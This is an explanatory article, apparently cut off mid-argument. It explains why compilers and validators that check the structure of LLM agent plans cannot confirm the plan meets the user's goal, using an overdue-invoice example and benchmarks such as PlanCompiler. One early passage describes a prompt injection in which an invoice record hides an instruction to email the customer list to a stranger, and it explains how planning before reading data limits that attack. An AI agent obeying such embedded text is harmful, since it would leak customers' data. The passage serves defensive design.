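# Why checking the structure of an LLM agent's plan cannot show that the plan achieves its goal

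## What is a compiled agent plan, and what does compilation guarantee?

An agent plan lists the steps an AI agent is to carry out, with their inputs, outputs and order. Many agent systems write such a plan from a request in ordinary language, check that it is well formed, and then run it. Compilation turns the request, or a rough first version of the plan, into a fully configured form that a program can execute. The name comes from the compilers that turn source code into runnable programs. A plan, like a program, can compile without errors and still do the wrong thing.

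### Language models, agents and plans

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to pick up patterns from a very large body of examples, rather than writing rules for it to follow. As a result, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, which matters a good deal for planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, lists this among the weaknesses of current systems.

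On its own, a model only produces text. An agent combines a model with tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account to pursue a goal, often one that a user has stated in natural language. Scaffolding is the code that connects the model to its tools.

Suppose that the owner of a small firm gives an agent this request: "send a reminder to every customer whose invoice is more than 30 days overdue". A reasonable plan has five steps:

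1. Load the unpaid invoices from the accounting system.
2. Filter them, keeping those more than 30 days overdue.
3. Group the remaining invoices by customer.
4. Draft one reminder per customer, using a language model.
5. Send the reminders.

The intended goal is what the user wants to be true after the run, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here the owner wants every customer with a long-overdue invoice to get a reminder and presumably wants nobody else to get one, though the second condition isn't in the request.

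An agent can work without a plan. In a common design called ReAct (short for "reason and act"), the model picks one action, looks at the result, and then picks the next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this with a design in which a planner writes the whole plan and a separate executor carries it out. The paper gives several reasons to separate the two. The planner needs a strong and expensive model, but perhaps only once per task, while the executor can be a smaller model or ordinary code. People can read the plan before the executor acts on it. Working through the whole problem first also often improves the model's reasoning.

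The planner also finishes before the agent reads any outside data, which improves security. If someone hides an instruction in an invoice record telling the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, the hidden text may end up in a reminder, but it cannot add a step to the plan. *Plover* (2026), which describes agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds that this helps with oversight because the logic of the task stays visible in the plan instead of being hidden in the code that executes it.

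The drawback is that, unless the system can revise its plan midway, the executor follows a flawed plan as faithfully as a good one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats choosing a suitable plan and executing it faithfully as two distinct capabilities, and existing systems can fail at either. Inspecting a plan before running it is therefore attractive, and Del Rosario and colleagues allow for an optional verifier, human or automated, that does so. A compiler's checks are about the most mechanical form of this inspection.

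### How NormCode compiles a plan

*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning language of that name and a compiler for it. It is a useful case because the paper lists both what compilation ensures and what it does not. The paper's concern is auditing. In a chain of ten LLM calls, developers often cannot tell what information the seventh call received, because text from earlier calls accumulates in a shared context. In NormCode, each step receives only the inputs that the plan explicitly passes to it.

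Each step is a statement that some result comes from performing an operation on some inputs. In NormCode's draft notation, the filter step of the invoice plan might look like this:

```
<- overdue invoices
    <= keep the invoices that are more than 30 days overdue
    <- unpaid invoices
```

The first line names the result, the second the operation and the third the input. The compiler enforces the format of the arrows and indentation, but the words after the arrows are free text.

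Compilation has four phases. The first, derivation, turns the request into a draft in this notation by identifying the pieces of data, the operations and which depends on which. An LLM may help with this phase, which Guan and colleagues call the most fragile component of the system. Formalization then gives every step a unique address, such as 1.2.3, and a type (a command, a judgement, a loop and so on), and fixes which input goes into which slot. It also produces a plain-English version for readers who do not know the notation. Post-formalization attaches resources, such as prompts, scripts, file locations and tools, and declares the shape of each piece of data.

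Activation, the last phase, writes two files in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The concept repository lists every piece of data in the plan, with its type, dimensions and any starting value. The inference repository lists every step, with its address, type, inputs, output and a bundle of settings called its working interpretation. The orchestrator, the program that runs the plan, loads both files and starts each step once its inputs are ready.

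People can review the plan between phases, which matters because the request is mostly interpreted during derivation. The later phases add detail to whatever draft they receive, so a misreading in the draft will reach the executable files unless a reviewer catches it.

NormCode also separates steps that deal with content, which Guan and colleagues call semantic, from steps that only move data, which they call syntactic. A semantic step, such as drafting a reminder, normally calls an LLM, costs money and can vary from run to run. A syntactic step, such as collecting the finished drafts into one list, selects, bundles, orders or repeats without examining content. It needs no LLM and gives the same output every time. *NormCode Canvas* (Guan, Li and Wang, 2026), a follow-up about the deployed system, reports that 60–70% of the steps in four working plans are syntactic. Most of a plan is therefore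 predictable, but the quality of the reminders depends on the semantic steps.

### What the compiler guarantees

Guan and colleagues list six properties that compilation ensures, but do not prove them. The argument about goals does not depend on doubting these properties.

| Guarantee | In plain words | In the invoice plan |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic validity | A program can parse the formal plan | No line breaks the rules of the notation |
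| Flow consistency | Step addresses are unique and follow the plan's hierarchy | "Filter" and "group" have different addresses |
| Sequence completeness | Every step has a valid type, which determines the routine that runs it | "Draft" is a command; going through the customers is a loop |
| Reference structure | Every piece of data has a declared type and dimensions | The invoices form a list with one entry per invoice |
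| Resource grounding | Every pointer to an outside resource has a link | "Load" points to a particular file |
| Complete configuration | Every step has all the settings that the orchestrator expects | "Draft" has a prompt, a tool and an order for its inputs |

All six come from structural checks, which test only the plan's form. The paper states that "compilation validates structure, not intent", and that it does not ensure semantic correctness, runtime success, logical soundness or optimal performance.

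A plan is semantically correct if carrying it out as written achieves the intended goal. NormCode's compiler receives the plan but no separate record of what the user wanted, so it has nothing to compare the plan with.

Runtime success means that a particular run finishes and every step does its job. Guan and colleagues mention that failed LLM calls and missing resources can prevent this. Resource grounding does not help much, because the link to the invoice file may be in place when the plan compiles, but someone could move the file an hour later.

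On performance, the authors warn only that some plans might be inefficient. The strict version of efficiency is optimality, which means that no other plan reaches the goal with fewer resources by a stated measure, such as the number of LLM calls. Two versions of the invoice plan can both compile even though the one that drafts a reminder for each invoice and then merges the drafts by customer makes more LLM calls than the one that groups the invoices first.

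A plan can have one of these properties without the others. The correct invoice plan fails when the mail server is down, an incorrect one can finish without an error, and a wasteful plan can still be correct.

Guan and colleagues explain "logical soundness" narrowly, as the absence of dependency cycles. Their orchestrator detects these cycles, not their compiler. A cycle arises when, say, the filter step needs the output of the grouping step while the grouping step needs the output of the filter step. The orchestrator only starts steps whose inputs are complete, so neither could begin.

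Other tools find cycles before anything runs. The compile step of weavegraph, a Rust workflow library, checks for cycles, missing entry points and unknown nodes. Amazon's Bedrock service can check a workflow's definition and return any errors (AWS, *ValidateFlowDefinition*), including cyclic connections (AWS, *FlowValidation*). *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026), a planning tool for industrial maintenance, lets each step depend only on earlier steps, which rules out cycles.

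Leaving cycles to the orchestrator is thus a design choice, and there can be reasons for it. LangGraph, an agent library, also compiles its workflows and checks their structure, but it permits loops on purpose. LangChain's *Graph API* describes a limit on the rounds in one run, which is 10,007 by default in recent versions. NormCode has dedicated loop operators, so a cycle check in its compiler seems feasible. The other three disclaimers differ because they depend on things that can't be determined from a plan's form: what the user wants, what happens during the run and what other plans would cost.

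Amazon and SPIN both call their structural checks "validation", which can mislead because the word means something much stronger in systems engineering. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines verification as checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation as checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. A structural check is at most a small piece of verification. Ozaki and Patel are careful to describe their validator's output as "not a task-level success judgment".

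### The evidence for NormCode

According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the evidence for agent designs is usually an end-to-end success rate, another LLM's judgement or a persuasive rationale. Guan and colleagues offer two demonstrations, and the first includes a success rate, but only for a single task.

That task was adding two numbers digit by digit. The plan had about 25 steps in three nested loops, which extracted the digits, summed them, kept the last digit of each sum for the answer, carried the rest to the next column and stopped when no digits and no carry were left. It reached 100% accuracy on numbers of up to 150 digits, though the paper does not report how many sums were run. The system generated Python code, and that code did the final arithmetic instead of the LLM, which is why the output is deterministic. The result is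 decent evidence that NormCode routes data correctly through loops and conditions, but it is little evidence about plans whose steps rely on a model's judgement at run time.

The version of the addition plan in the paper's appendix divides each digit sum by 10. Adding numbers in base 12, another use mentioned in the paper, requires dividing by 12. A plan with the wrong divisor would give wrong sums, but it would have the same addresses, types, data shapes and settings as the correct plan, and would satisfy all six guarantees.

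The second demonstration is NormCode's own compiler, written as a NormCode plan of about 50 steps that covers all four phases. The orchestrator ran the plan and produced the two repositories and the intermediate files. This shows that the language can express a long process with loops, conditions and points for human review, but not that the plans the compiler produced did what their users wanted.

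The follow-up paper adds four plans, which generate slide presentations, edit code, compile other plans and control NormCode's own interface. Guan, Li and Wang write that the compiler reliably produces executable plans for tasks with a clear sequence, such as contract review, but that a person or a coding assistant still has to write plans with more complex logic. They explicitly do not claim that the final results are universally better in quality, and neither paper measures how often compiled plans meet their users' goals. The first paper leaves comparison with other frameworks on established benchmarks to future work.

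### The invoice plan's faulty twin

Now take the invoice plan and change one line. The filter step keeps invoices issued more than 30 days ago, where the original kept invoices more than 30 days overdue:

```
<- overdue invoices
    <= keep the invoices issued more than 30 days ago
    <- unpaid invoices
```

The mistake is easy to make because users of Microsoft's Business Central accounting software can sort unpaid balances by posting date, due date or document date, as Microsoft's *Aged Receivables (Back Dating)* explains. An older Microsoft help page, *Aged Accounts Receivable Report*, says that counting from the due date gives the number of days a transaction is overdue, while counting from the document date gives the number of days since that date.

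The faulty twin passes every check that the original passes. It parses, its addresses are the same, and each step has the same type, inputs, resources and settings. The two plans differ only in their free text, which the compiler does not interpret. If a script does the filtering, they differ only in which field the script names, and both fields exist and hold dates.

The two plans treat customers differently. An invoice issued on 1 March with 30 days to pay falls due on 31 March. On 5 April it is 5 days overdue but 35 days old, and the twin sends a reminder while the original plan does not. If the customer had 60 days to pay, the twin would send that reminder 25 days before the due date.

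The fault is also hard to spot afterwards. Every invoice more than 30 days overdue is more than 30 days old, as long as it was not due before it was issued. The twin therefore reaches every customer who should get a reminder, and its only error is sending extra messages.

NormCode does offer one chance to catch this before the run. The plain-English version of the plan would keep the words "issued more than 30 days ago", and a bookkeeper reading it might well object. Guan and colleagues intend domain experts to review plans in this way. But the bookkeeper would be checking the plan against the owner's intention, using knowledge of what the firm means by "overdue" that is not in the compiled files.

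## How do structural checks work, and which errors get past them?

The faulty twin gets past NormCode's compiler, but other systems run more checks, and some catch mistakes that NormCode's six guarantees don't cover. Most of these systems combine a few standard algorithms that treat the plan as a graph. Each step is a node, and an edge runs from one step to another when the second uses the first one's output. The edges of the invoice plan form a simple chain from "load" to "send".

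### The main algorithms on the invoice plan

In JSON, the filter step might look like this:

```
{"step": "filter",
 "operation": "filter_rows",
 "input": "unpaid_invoices",
 "condition": "days_overdue > 30",
 "output": "overdue_invoices"}
```

Schema conformance is the simplest test. A schema lists the fields a step must have and the type of value each may hold. The filter step fails if it has no output, or if it has a number where the schema requires text. But the schema accepts any text as the condition, so "days_since_issue > 30" also conforms.

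For reference resolution, the checker goes through the steps in order and keeps a list of the names defined so far. Each step's inputs must already be on the list, and its outputs are then added. If the filter step misspells its input as "unpaid_invoice", the checker rejects the plan. But if the grouping step uses "unpaid_invoices" by mistake instead of "overdue_invoices", the reference still resolves because both names are already defined, and every customer with an unpaid invoice will get a reminder.

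Each operation declares the type of data it takes and the type it produces. Type matching checks that the type produced at one end of each edge matches the type taken at the other. This catches a drafting step that receives single invoices when it needs customers with all their invoices. It doesn't catch the miswired grouping step, because the right input and the wrong one are both lists of invoices. A designer could give overdue invoices their own type, but the filter step would then produce that type even if its condition was wrong.

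To find cycles, a checker can use Kahn's algorithm, which tries to put the steps in an order where each one comes after everything it depends on (a topological sort):

1. Count the incoming edges of every step.
2. Remove a step whose count is zero, and subtract one from the count of each step it feeds.
3. Repeat until no remaining step has a count of zero.

If the algorithm removes every step, the order of removal is a valid order of execution. If any steps remain, the plan has a cycle. In the invoice plan, "load" has a count of zero and the other four steps each have a count of one, so the algorithm removes all five in turn. If the plan also had an edge from "group" back to "filter", "filter" would start with a count of two. Removing "load" would lower that count to one, leaving no step with a count of zero. The four remaining steps would include "draft" and "send", which aren't part of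 the cycle but depend on it.

To test reachability, the checker starts at the first step, follows the graph's edges and marks every step it reaches. An unmarked step can never run. A second search works backwards from the last step and marks every step that can lead to it. This backward search catches the miswired grouping step indirectly. It leaves "filter" unmarked, because no step uses the filter's output any more and so "filter" no longer leads to "send".

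The faulty twin survives all of these tests, because none of them looks at what the filter's condition means.

### Checks that have to wait for the run

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a security system in which a model writes a complete plan in a small JSON language before any tool runs. A validator then checks that every step has its required fields, that the plan defines each variable before using it, that variables created inside a loop or branch are used only there, and that conditions use only permitted comparisons. Some other checks cannot run in advance because the data they need doesn't exist yet.

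The validator does not test whether a tool call's arguments fit the tool's schema. The "send" step, for example, gets its addresses from an earlier step, so the plan contains only a reference to them. SPA tests the values when it calls the tool and ends the whole query if they don't fit, but by then earlier steps have run. If the fortieth customer has no email address, 39 reminders may have gone out.

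Girrens and Wang tested SPA on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, chat, travel and banking tools. With SPA's restrictions on information flow switched off, about 81% of trials reached execution, and 53% of tasks succeeded when the agent was not under attack. About a third of the plans that started executing therefore probably failed to do the task, though the two percentages may not cover exactly the same runs.

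### Agentproof: paths and ordering rules

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) takes graph search further. Its tool reads the workflow graph directly from four agent libraries (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK), so developers don't have to describe the workflow again for the checker. It then checks whether each of six conditions holds for the graph.

| Predicate | Requirement | An invoice workflow that fails it |
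|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit | Nothing leads to "finished" |
| Reverse reachability | Every step that a run can reach has a path to an exit | "Draft" and "revise" pass work back and forth with no way out |
| No dead ends | Every step except an exit has a next step | Nobody connected "draft" to "send" |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a branching step is marked as conditional | The branch for large customers has no condition |
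| Human gate | At least one step involves a human | Nobody approves anything |
| Tool declaration | Every tool step names its tool | "Send" names no email tool |

When a check fails, the tool prints a path that shows the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails are still sent, so testing could easily miss the mistake, but the search finds it at once.

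A human step can satisfy the human-gate predicate even if it comes too late to stop an action, as when the owner reads a list of reminders after they have gone out. An optional, stricter version takes a list of sensitive tools, deletes all human steps from the graph and searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool such as "send", some path avoids approval. Both versions depend on recognising human steps, which the checker does for LangGraph by looking for "human" in the step's name. It would treat an approval step called "manager_signoff" as an ordinary model call.

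Agentproof also checks rules about order, such as "a human review must follow a drafted email". It turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states when certain events occur. The automaton for this rule has three states: idle, waiting and violated. A draft moves it from idle to waiting, a review moves it back to idle, and another draft while it is waiting moves it to violated.

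The tool then searches over pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. Suppose the invoice plan drafts and sends reminders in a loop, one customer at a time, with no review. The search begins at the entry with the automaton idle. The first draft changes the state to waiting, and sending leaves it unchanged. When the loop returns to the drafting step, the automaton moves to violated, and the tool reports the path that led there. With seven steps (counting an entry and an exit) and three states, there are at most 21 pairs, so the search can cover every path through the graph, even though a loop allows infinitely many.

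The result is different if the plan drafts all the reminders in a single step. The automaton then ends in the waiting state, which is not a violation under the paper's definition, even though nobody has reviewed the drafts. However, Xavier and colleagues report that their tool flagged a missing review after a drafted email in one workflow, so either that workflow contains a loop or the tool is stricter than the definition.

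One of the paper's sample rules, "Deploy approval", requires an approval after each software deployment. A workflow that deploys first and asks afterwards satisfies this rule, though a company with an approval policy presumably wants the approval first. The stricter version of the human gate requires approval before the action.

The authors tested Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, including two with dead ends and one in which brainstorming agents take turns forever. Ten lacked a human step that the rule required, though the authors acknowledge that some of those tasks may not need one. They wrote the workflows and deliberately included known mistakes, so the results show that the tool can find such defects, but don't measure how common they are in practice.

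### Workflow soundness

Researchers on business processes studied the same problems long before LLM agents existed. *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, surveys the work. It models a workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place to show how far a case has got. Starting parallel branches turns one token into several, and a step that joins the branches waits for a token from each. A workflow is sound if it meets three conditions:

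- A case can always still finish, whatever has happened to it so far.
- When a case finishes, no tokens remain anywhere else.
- Every step can run on at least one route.

Tokens matter because a search for paths misses some deadlocks. Suppose the invoice plan emails small customers and sends letters to large ones, and the next step waits for both branches. Each customer goes down only one branch, so the next step waits forever for the other. A reachability check misses this deadlock because every step has a path to the end. Many of the errors that researchers found in 604 process models from the software company SAP were mismatches of this kind between splits and joins.

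The survey also reports error rates closer to those found in practice, although for process models that predate LLM agents. At least 10% of more than 2,000 process models had errors, as did 20.9% of the SAP models. Some of the SAP errors came from misunderstanding the subject matter. One model got stuck as soon as two people applied for a job, because its designers had confused filling the job with handling an application for it. A structural check can expose such a misunderstanding only if it happens to block the process.

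van der Aalst and colleagues describe the problems that soundness rules out as those one can detect "without domain knowledge". The nets in their survey contain no data, no resources and no interaction with other systems. The invoice plan and its faulty twin have the same net, so they are equally sound. Adding features such as cancellation or priorities also makes most versions of soundness undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every workflow.

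*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a scheduler for LLM agents and describes its graph checks as requiring no domain knowledge. The checks miss plans that are structurally valid but strategically wrong. The paper's example is a plan that gets the dependencies right but runs steps one after another when they could run in parallel.

### PlanCompiler: what the checks missed in 300 tasks

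Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, offers an unusually direct measurement of what such checks miss. The system gives a model a registry of 25 ready-made steps, such as reading a table, filtering it or saving it. The model picks steps from the registry, sets their parameters and writes the plan in JSON. A validator then checks that:

1. every step exists in the registry;
2. every edge connects steps that are in the plan;
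3. types match along every edge;
4. the graph has no cycle, by Kahn's algorithm;
5. no step is unconnected;
6. every step after the first has exactly one input;
7. every required parameter is present.

The last check tests only whether something is present. A filter must have a condition, for example, but the validator does not test whether the condition makes sense or even whether it will run. If the plan fails validation, the attempt ends. If it passes, a compiler assembles a Python program from stored templates and runs it without further model calls.

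The benchmark has 300 data-processing tasks in six sets of 50. Sets A to D require progressively longer plans. Set E covers missing values, data types and the format of summary tables, and set F involves moving data into a database and back out. Each system attempted every task three times, and a task counted as a success only if all three attempts succeeded. Depending on the task, the criteria could require an output file to exist, have a column with a particular name, have a certain number of rows or be sorted in a given direction, or require the program to print particular text.

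For comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Python programs directly from the same task descriptions. PlanCompiler's planner was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

| Set | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3–5 steps | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| B: 5–8 steps | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| C: 8–10 steps | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| D: 10 or more steps | 48 | 38 | 36 |
| E: data formats | 44 | 20 | 26 |
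| F: database round trips | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| Total out of 300 | 278 | 202 | 187 |

The checks can't be the direct cause of PlanCompiler's large lead. The system never retries, so a rejection can make a failure happen earlier but can't turn it into a success. The registry is a more likely explanation. Some of GPT-4.1's programs imported libraries that don't exist, called outdated functions or used variable names inconsistently, and the registry's ready-made steps leave little room for such mistakes. Harikumar also designed the benchmark to fit the registry, and presents the results as evidence about this class of task only.

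### The 22 failures

PlanCompiler failed on 22 tasks. In nine of them, the validator rejected a plan because of mismatched types, which are the errors type matching is meant to catch. All nine involved SQLite, which stores a database in a single file. In seven, the planner saved a table to the database and then added a step for opening a database file. That step takes a file path, but it received a connection to an already open database. In the other two, the planner passed the connection straight to a step that takes a table.

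The remaining 13 tasks passed all seven checks, compiled and ran without an error, and still missed the required output. All of them involved aggregation, here counting the rows in each group, such as invoices per customer. The registry has a step for this, whose output always has a column called "count". The planner mostly used a different step, which runs a database query written in SQL, and put the counting inside the query. The resulting column was called "COUNT(*)" instead of "count", as the benchmark required. The validator missed this because it treats the query as plain text and does not examine it.

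The model need not have been trying to avoid anything, though Harikumar calls this "constraint evasion". Most people who know SQL would also count rows in a query. The validator restricts one way of aggregating data but leaves aggregation inside queries unrestricted.

Passing all seven checks raises a task's chance of success by about three percentage points, from 92.7% to 95.5%. Of the 300 tasks, 278 succeeded. The validator rejected the plans for nine tasks, leaving 291 that passed. No task can succeed without passing, so all 278 successes are among those 291.

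The gain is smaller when counted by run. Three attempts at each of 300 tasks make 900 runs, and the validator rejected 12. Those 12 were among the 27 runs of the nine tasks, so the planner often produced an acceptable plan on another attempt at the same task. The other 13 tasks had between 13 and 39 failed runs in total. Across that range, the success rate is about 1.3 points higher among runs that passed the validator than among all runs, assuming that the accepted runs of the nine tasks succeeded.

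Both calculations probably understate what the validator could do elsewhere. The test software repaired plans before validation. If the list of edges was malformed, incomplete or out of order, the software connected the steps in a simple chain instead. Cycles, unconnected steps and extra inputs could hardly occur after that, so the benchmark barely tested the checks for them.

### Did the wrong column name defeat the goal?

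Whether the 13 tasks really failed depends on what the output is for. If another program reads the file and looks for a column called "count", a different name breaks that program, and the user doesn't get what they need. But if someone only wants to see how many invoices each customer has, a column called "COUNT(*)" meets that goal even though it violates the benchmark's rule.

Whether a wrong column name counts as a failure also affects the comparison. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures also came from naming the count column something else, such as "frequency" or "total". If any name is accepted and nothing else was wrong with those outputs, PlanCompiler rises to 291 successes and GPT-4.1 to about 246, which shrinks the gap from 76 tasks to about 45. Every task that passed validation would then count as a success, so passing would seem to guarantee that the plan works.

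The criteria are mostly about form, and none of them checks whether the figures in the output file are correct. A plan that counted the wrong thing could satisfy them as long as the file had the right columns and number of rows.

Harikumar ran into this problem during development, when the sorting step had an optional direction setting with a default. Some tasks required descending order, but the planner left the setting out and the program sorted the wrong way. These plans passed validation. They also passed the benchmark, which at that stage only tested whether the column existed. Harikumar then made the direction a required parameter and added a sort-order criterion to the benchmark. Validation now catches a plan that omits the direction, but a plan that specifies ascending order when the user wanted descending still passes validation, and only the new criterion catches it.

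The faulty invoice plan would pass PlanCompiler's validator for the same reason, since its filter has a condition. The benchmark's criteria would catch it only if someone had worked out in advance how many rows the output should have.

### Wrong values in valid fields

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of company workflows, describes similar errors, in which agents call the right tool with the wrong business meaning. One agent set the status of a personnel task to "draft" when the correct value was "ready". A schema check would miss this error if the schema permits both values. Another agent tried to update a record, failed, and created a new one instead. The resulting data can look consistent even though it is attached to the wrong object.

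Connections between steps can be wrong in the same way. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes two versions of a workflow with different dependencies. Both are valid, but only one is a correct plan for the task.

*Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI* (2026) presents a method for generating image-making workflows in ComfyUI, a program in which users build workflows by connecting nodes. The method produced workflows that ran in 86.9% of cases and did what the instruction asked in 61.1%, so about 30% of the workflows that ran did not do what was asked (1 − 61.1/86.9). Running is a stronger test than passing a structural check, since a well-formed workflow can still crash.

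### Do current models still make structural mistakes?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, write that current advanced models "seldom make structural mistakes", which makes linters (programs that check form) less useful. They give no figures for this, and their experiment can't provide any because they discarded the workflows that failed a linter before testing the rest with a deeper check.

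Some evidence suggests that models make few structural errors. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, 93% of candidate workflows (42,127 of 45,246) passed structural validation. PlanCompiler's validator rejected just over 1% of runs, even though GPT-4o-mini was not an advanced model at the time. A survey respondent in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported that many failures were outputs that looked correct but were logically wrong, rather than syntax errors. However, the systems behind both figures cleaned up the dependencies before checking them, so the models may have made more errors than the validators recorded.

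SPA has no such repair stage. With the restrictions on information flow turned off, about 19% of its trials never reached execution. Malformed plans are the most likely reason, because the check on form was the main check still running. The planner was GPT-5.4-nano, a small model that had only just seen a description of the language it was writing in.

*A Semantically-Grounded Agentic Framework for Assisting BPMN Model Instance Execution*, a 2026 conference paper by Sousa, Guelfi and Ries, reports worse results. Nine models wrote process diagrams in BPMN, a standard business notation, for 40 scenarios. Prompted directly, the models passed a six-level check 46.4% of the time, and only 5.8% at the first attempt. GPT-5 passed 97.5% in the end but 32.5% at first. A diagram can fail the check without being broken, because the six levels include matters of style, such as having no more than four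 tasks in a row without a branch. The paper also says that the direct-prompting baseline had no repair mechanism, which makes GPT-5's rise from 32.5% to 97.5% hard to explain.

Even with that study's own system of specialised agents and repeated repair, the pass rate fell from 95.2% on scenarios about basic syntax to 75.7% on those about the shape of the whole graph, such as whether every split has a matching join. So the claim by Wang and colleagues seems about right for capable models that write short plans in a familiar format, but it is doubtful for small models, unfamiliar languages and workflows with parallel branches.

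Where the claim holds, the conclusion about linters is also partly right. If 93% of plans pass, passing multiplies a plan's chance of success by at most 1/0.93, or about 1.08, so a 50% chance would rise to at most 54%. Rejections are still useful because the checks are so fast. Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps, and finding a dead end before the plan runs prevents it from leaving half the customers without a reminder.

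## Why can no structural check show that a plan reaches its goal?

The checks described so far are fairly simple, and it is easy to write a more thorough one that catches the faulty invoice plan. For example, a check that rejects every filter mentioning the issue date would reject the faulty plan and accept the original. But another owner might use "overdue" loosely and want to chase every unpaid invoice that is more than 30 days old. For that owner, the same check would accept the wrong plan and reject the right one, and nothing in either plan shows which owner made the request.

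### The central result

Four things determine whether a run reaches the intended goal:

- p, the plan;
- i, the user's intention;
- w, the world, meaning everything outside the plan that affects the run, such as the invoice records and the mail server;
- m, the behaviour of the models and tools, meaning what each of them returns for each input.

Let G(p, i, w, m) stand for the claim that carrying out plan p in world w, with models and tools that behave as in m, brings about what i requires. A structural check S(p) takes only the plan as input and returns "accept" or "reject". The check is sound if, whenever it accepts p, G(p, i, w, m) is true for every possible i, w and m.

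Two intentions are incompatible if, in some possible world and with some possible behaviour of the models and tools, no plan satisfies both. If any two possible intentions are incompatible, a sound structural check must reject every plan. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a sound check S accepts some plan p, and let i₁ and i₂ be intentions that no plan can satisfy together in world w with behaviour m.
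2. The intention is not an input to S, so S accepts p whichever of the two the user has in mind.
3. Because S is sound, G(p, i₁, w, m) and G(p, i₂, w, m) are both true.
4. Then p satisfies both intentions, which is impossible. So S accepts no plan.

The two owners have incompatible intentions. They disagree about a customer whose only unpaid invoice is more than 30 days old but less than 30 days overdue. The owner who counts from the issue date wants to send this customer a reminder, and the owner who counts from the due date does not. No plan can satisfy both, so a check that never accepts the wrong plan for either owner must reject every plan, including both versions, and is therefore useless.

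The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that any plan might come with either intention. If the planner never misread a request, the faulty twin would appear only when the owner wanted it, and a check that accepted every plan would be sound. But that guarantee would come entirely from the planner's reliability, not from the check.

The proof also assumes that no plan satisfies both owners, which is false if a plan can include a question. The invoice plan could start by asking the owner which date to count from, then branch on the answer. It would suit both owners as long as they replied and meant what they said. But whether they do is a fact about the world, and the check doesn't take that as input either.

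Relaxing the soundness requirement has limited benefit, because the check's verdict depends only on the plan and so can't contain any information about the owner that the plan lacks. Suppose half the owners who get the same plan count from the due date and half from the issue date. If the two groups need different results, the plan is right for at most half of the owners, whatever the check returns.

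### The same plan in different worlds

Suppose two firms use the same plan, and both owners count from the due date. The first firm's bookkeeper enters payments on the day they arrive, while the second firm's enters them every Friday. A customer of the second firm pays an old invoice on Monday, and the plan runs on Wednesday. The accounting system still lists the invoice as unpaid, so the plan sends a reminder to someone who has already paid. The plan would have worked in the first firm because the payment would have been entered on Monday.

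A sound check can therefore accept only plans that succeed in every possible world. If the mail server is down all day in one of those worlds, no plan that has to send email that day qualifies. That standard is unreasonable, so anyone checking plans in practice would set such worlds aside. But deciding which worlds to set aside takes knowledge of the firm that isn't in the plan, such as when the bookkeeper enters payments.

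Unlike the intention, much of the world can be observed by a plan's steps during the run. A more careful plan could look up recent bank transfers before sending anything, and it would then work in both firms if the bank's records were current. But someone has to think of the problem before adding such a step, and a structural check can't detect that the step is missing unless someone has written a rule requiring it.

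### The same plan with different model behaviour

The result can vary even when the state of the world is also fixed. Suppose the payment records are up to date, the mail server works, and a customer owes €400. The drafting step sends a language model the customer's invoices with a request for a polite reminder. In one run the model writes that the customer owes €400. In another it writes €4,000, or leaves the amount out. The prompt and settings are identical in every run, so a structural check returns the same verdict for each.

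Some plans can avoid this dependence. If a script inserts the name and amount into a fixed template, the reminder no longer depends on what a language model writes. NormCode's separation of semantic from syntactic steps shows which steps still depend on a model's output. But a syntactic step can also keep a plan from reaching its goal. The miswired grouping step, for example, does exactly what its settings specify and still leads to reminders for the wrong people. Guan and colleagues argue that syntactic steps never fail unexpectedly, so the cause of a failed plan must lie in a semantic step. That is reasonable for failures during execution, but too strong for failures to reach the goal.

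### Plans with the same skeleton

Some checks also ignore information that is in the plan. A plan's skeleton is what remains after all the free text in its prompts, conditions and queries is blanked out. Many structural checks depend only on the skeleton, so their result must be the same for any two plans that share one. If only one of those plans is right, the result is wrong for at least one of them. This is true even when the intention, the world and the behaviour of the models are all fixed and known.

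For example, the drafting prompt could be an instruction to write a reminder that states the amount due, or a message thanking the customer for paying. Both prompts are text in the same field. Guan and colleagues deliberately made NormCode's syntax strict only where compilation requires it and allowed natural language elsewhere. That makes plans easier to write, but it means the compiler doesn't check much of what determines whether they succeed.

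A designer can make a structural check catch more errors. PlanCompiler's validator missed wrongly named columns because it treated SQL queries as plain text, and a validator that parsed the queries could have found the names. This is possible because SQL has an exact grammar and a defined meaning. A prompt has neither, and its effect depends on the model that receives it. A second language model could read the prompt and give an opinion, but it would need to know what was intended to judge whether the prompt was the right one.

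### Undecidability is a further obstacle

So far the difficulty has been missing information. But even with an exact statement of the goal, a complete description of the world and a rule for what every model and tool returns, for some plans no computation could determine whether they reach the goal.

The reason is Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their authors wrote them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. The invoice plan shows why:

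1. Take any program Q that only calculates in its own memory and doesn't touch the invoices or the mail server.
2. Build a plan that first runs Q and, once Q has finished, carries out the correct invoice plan.
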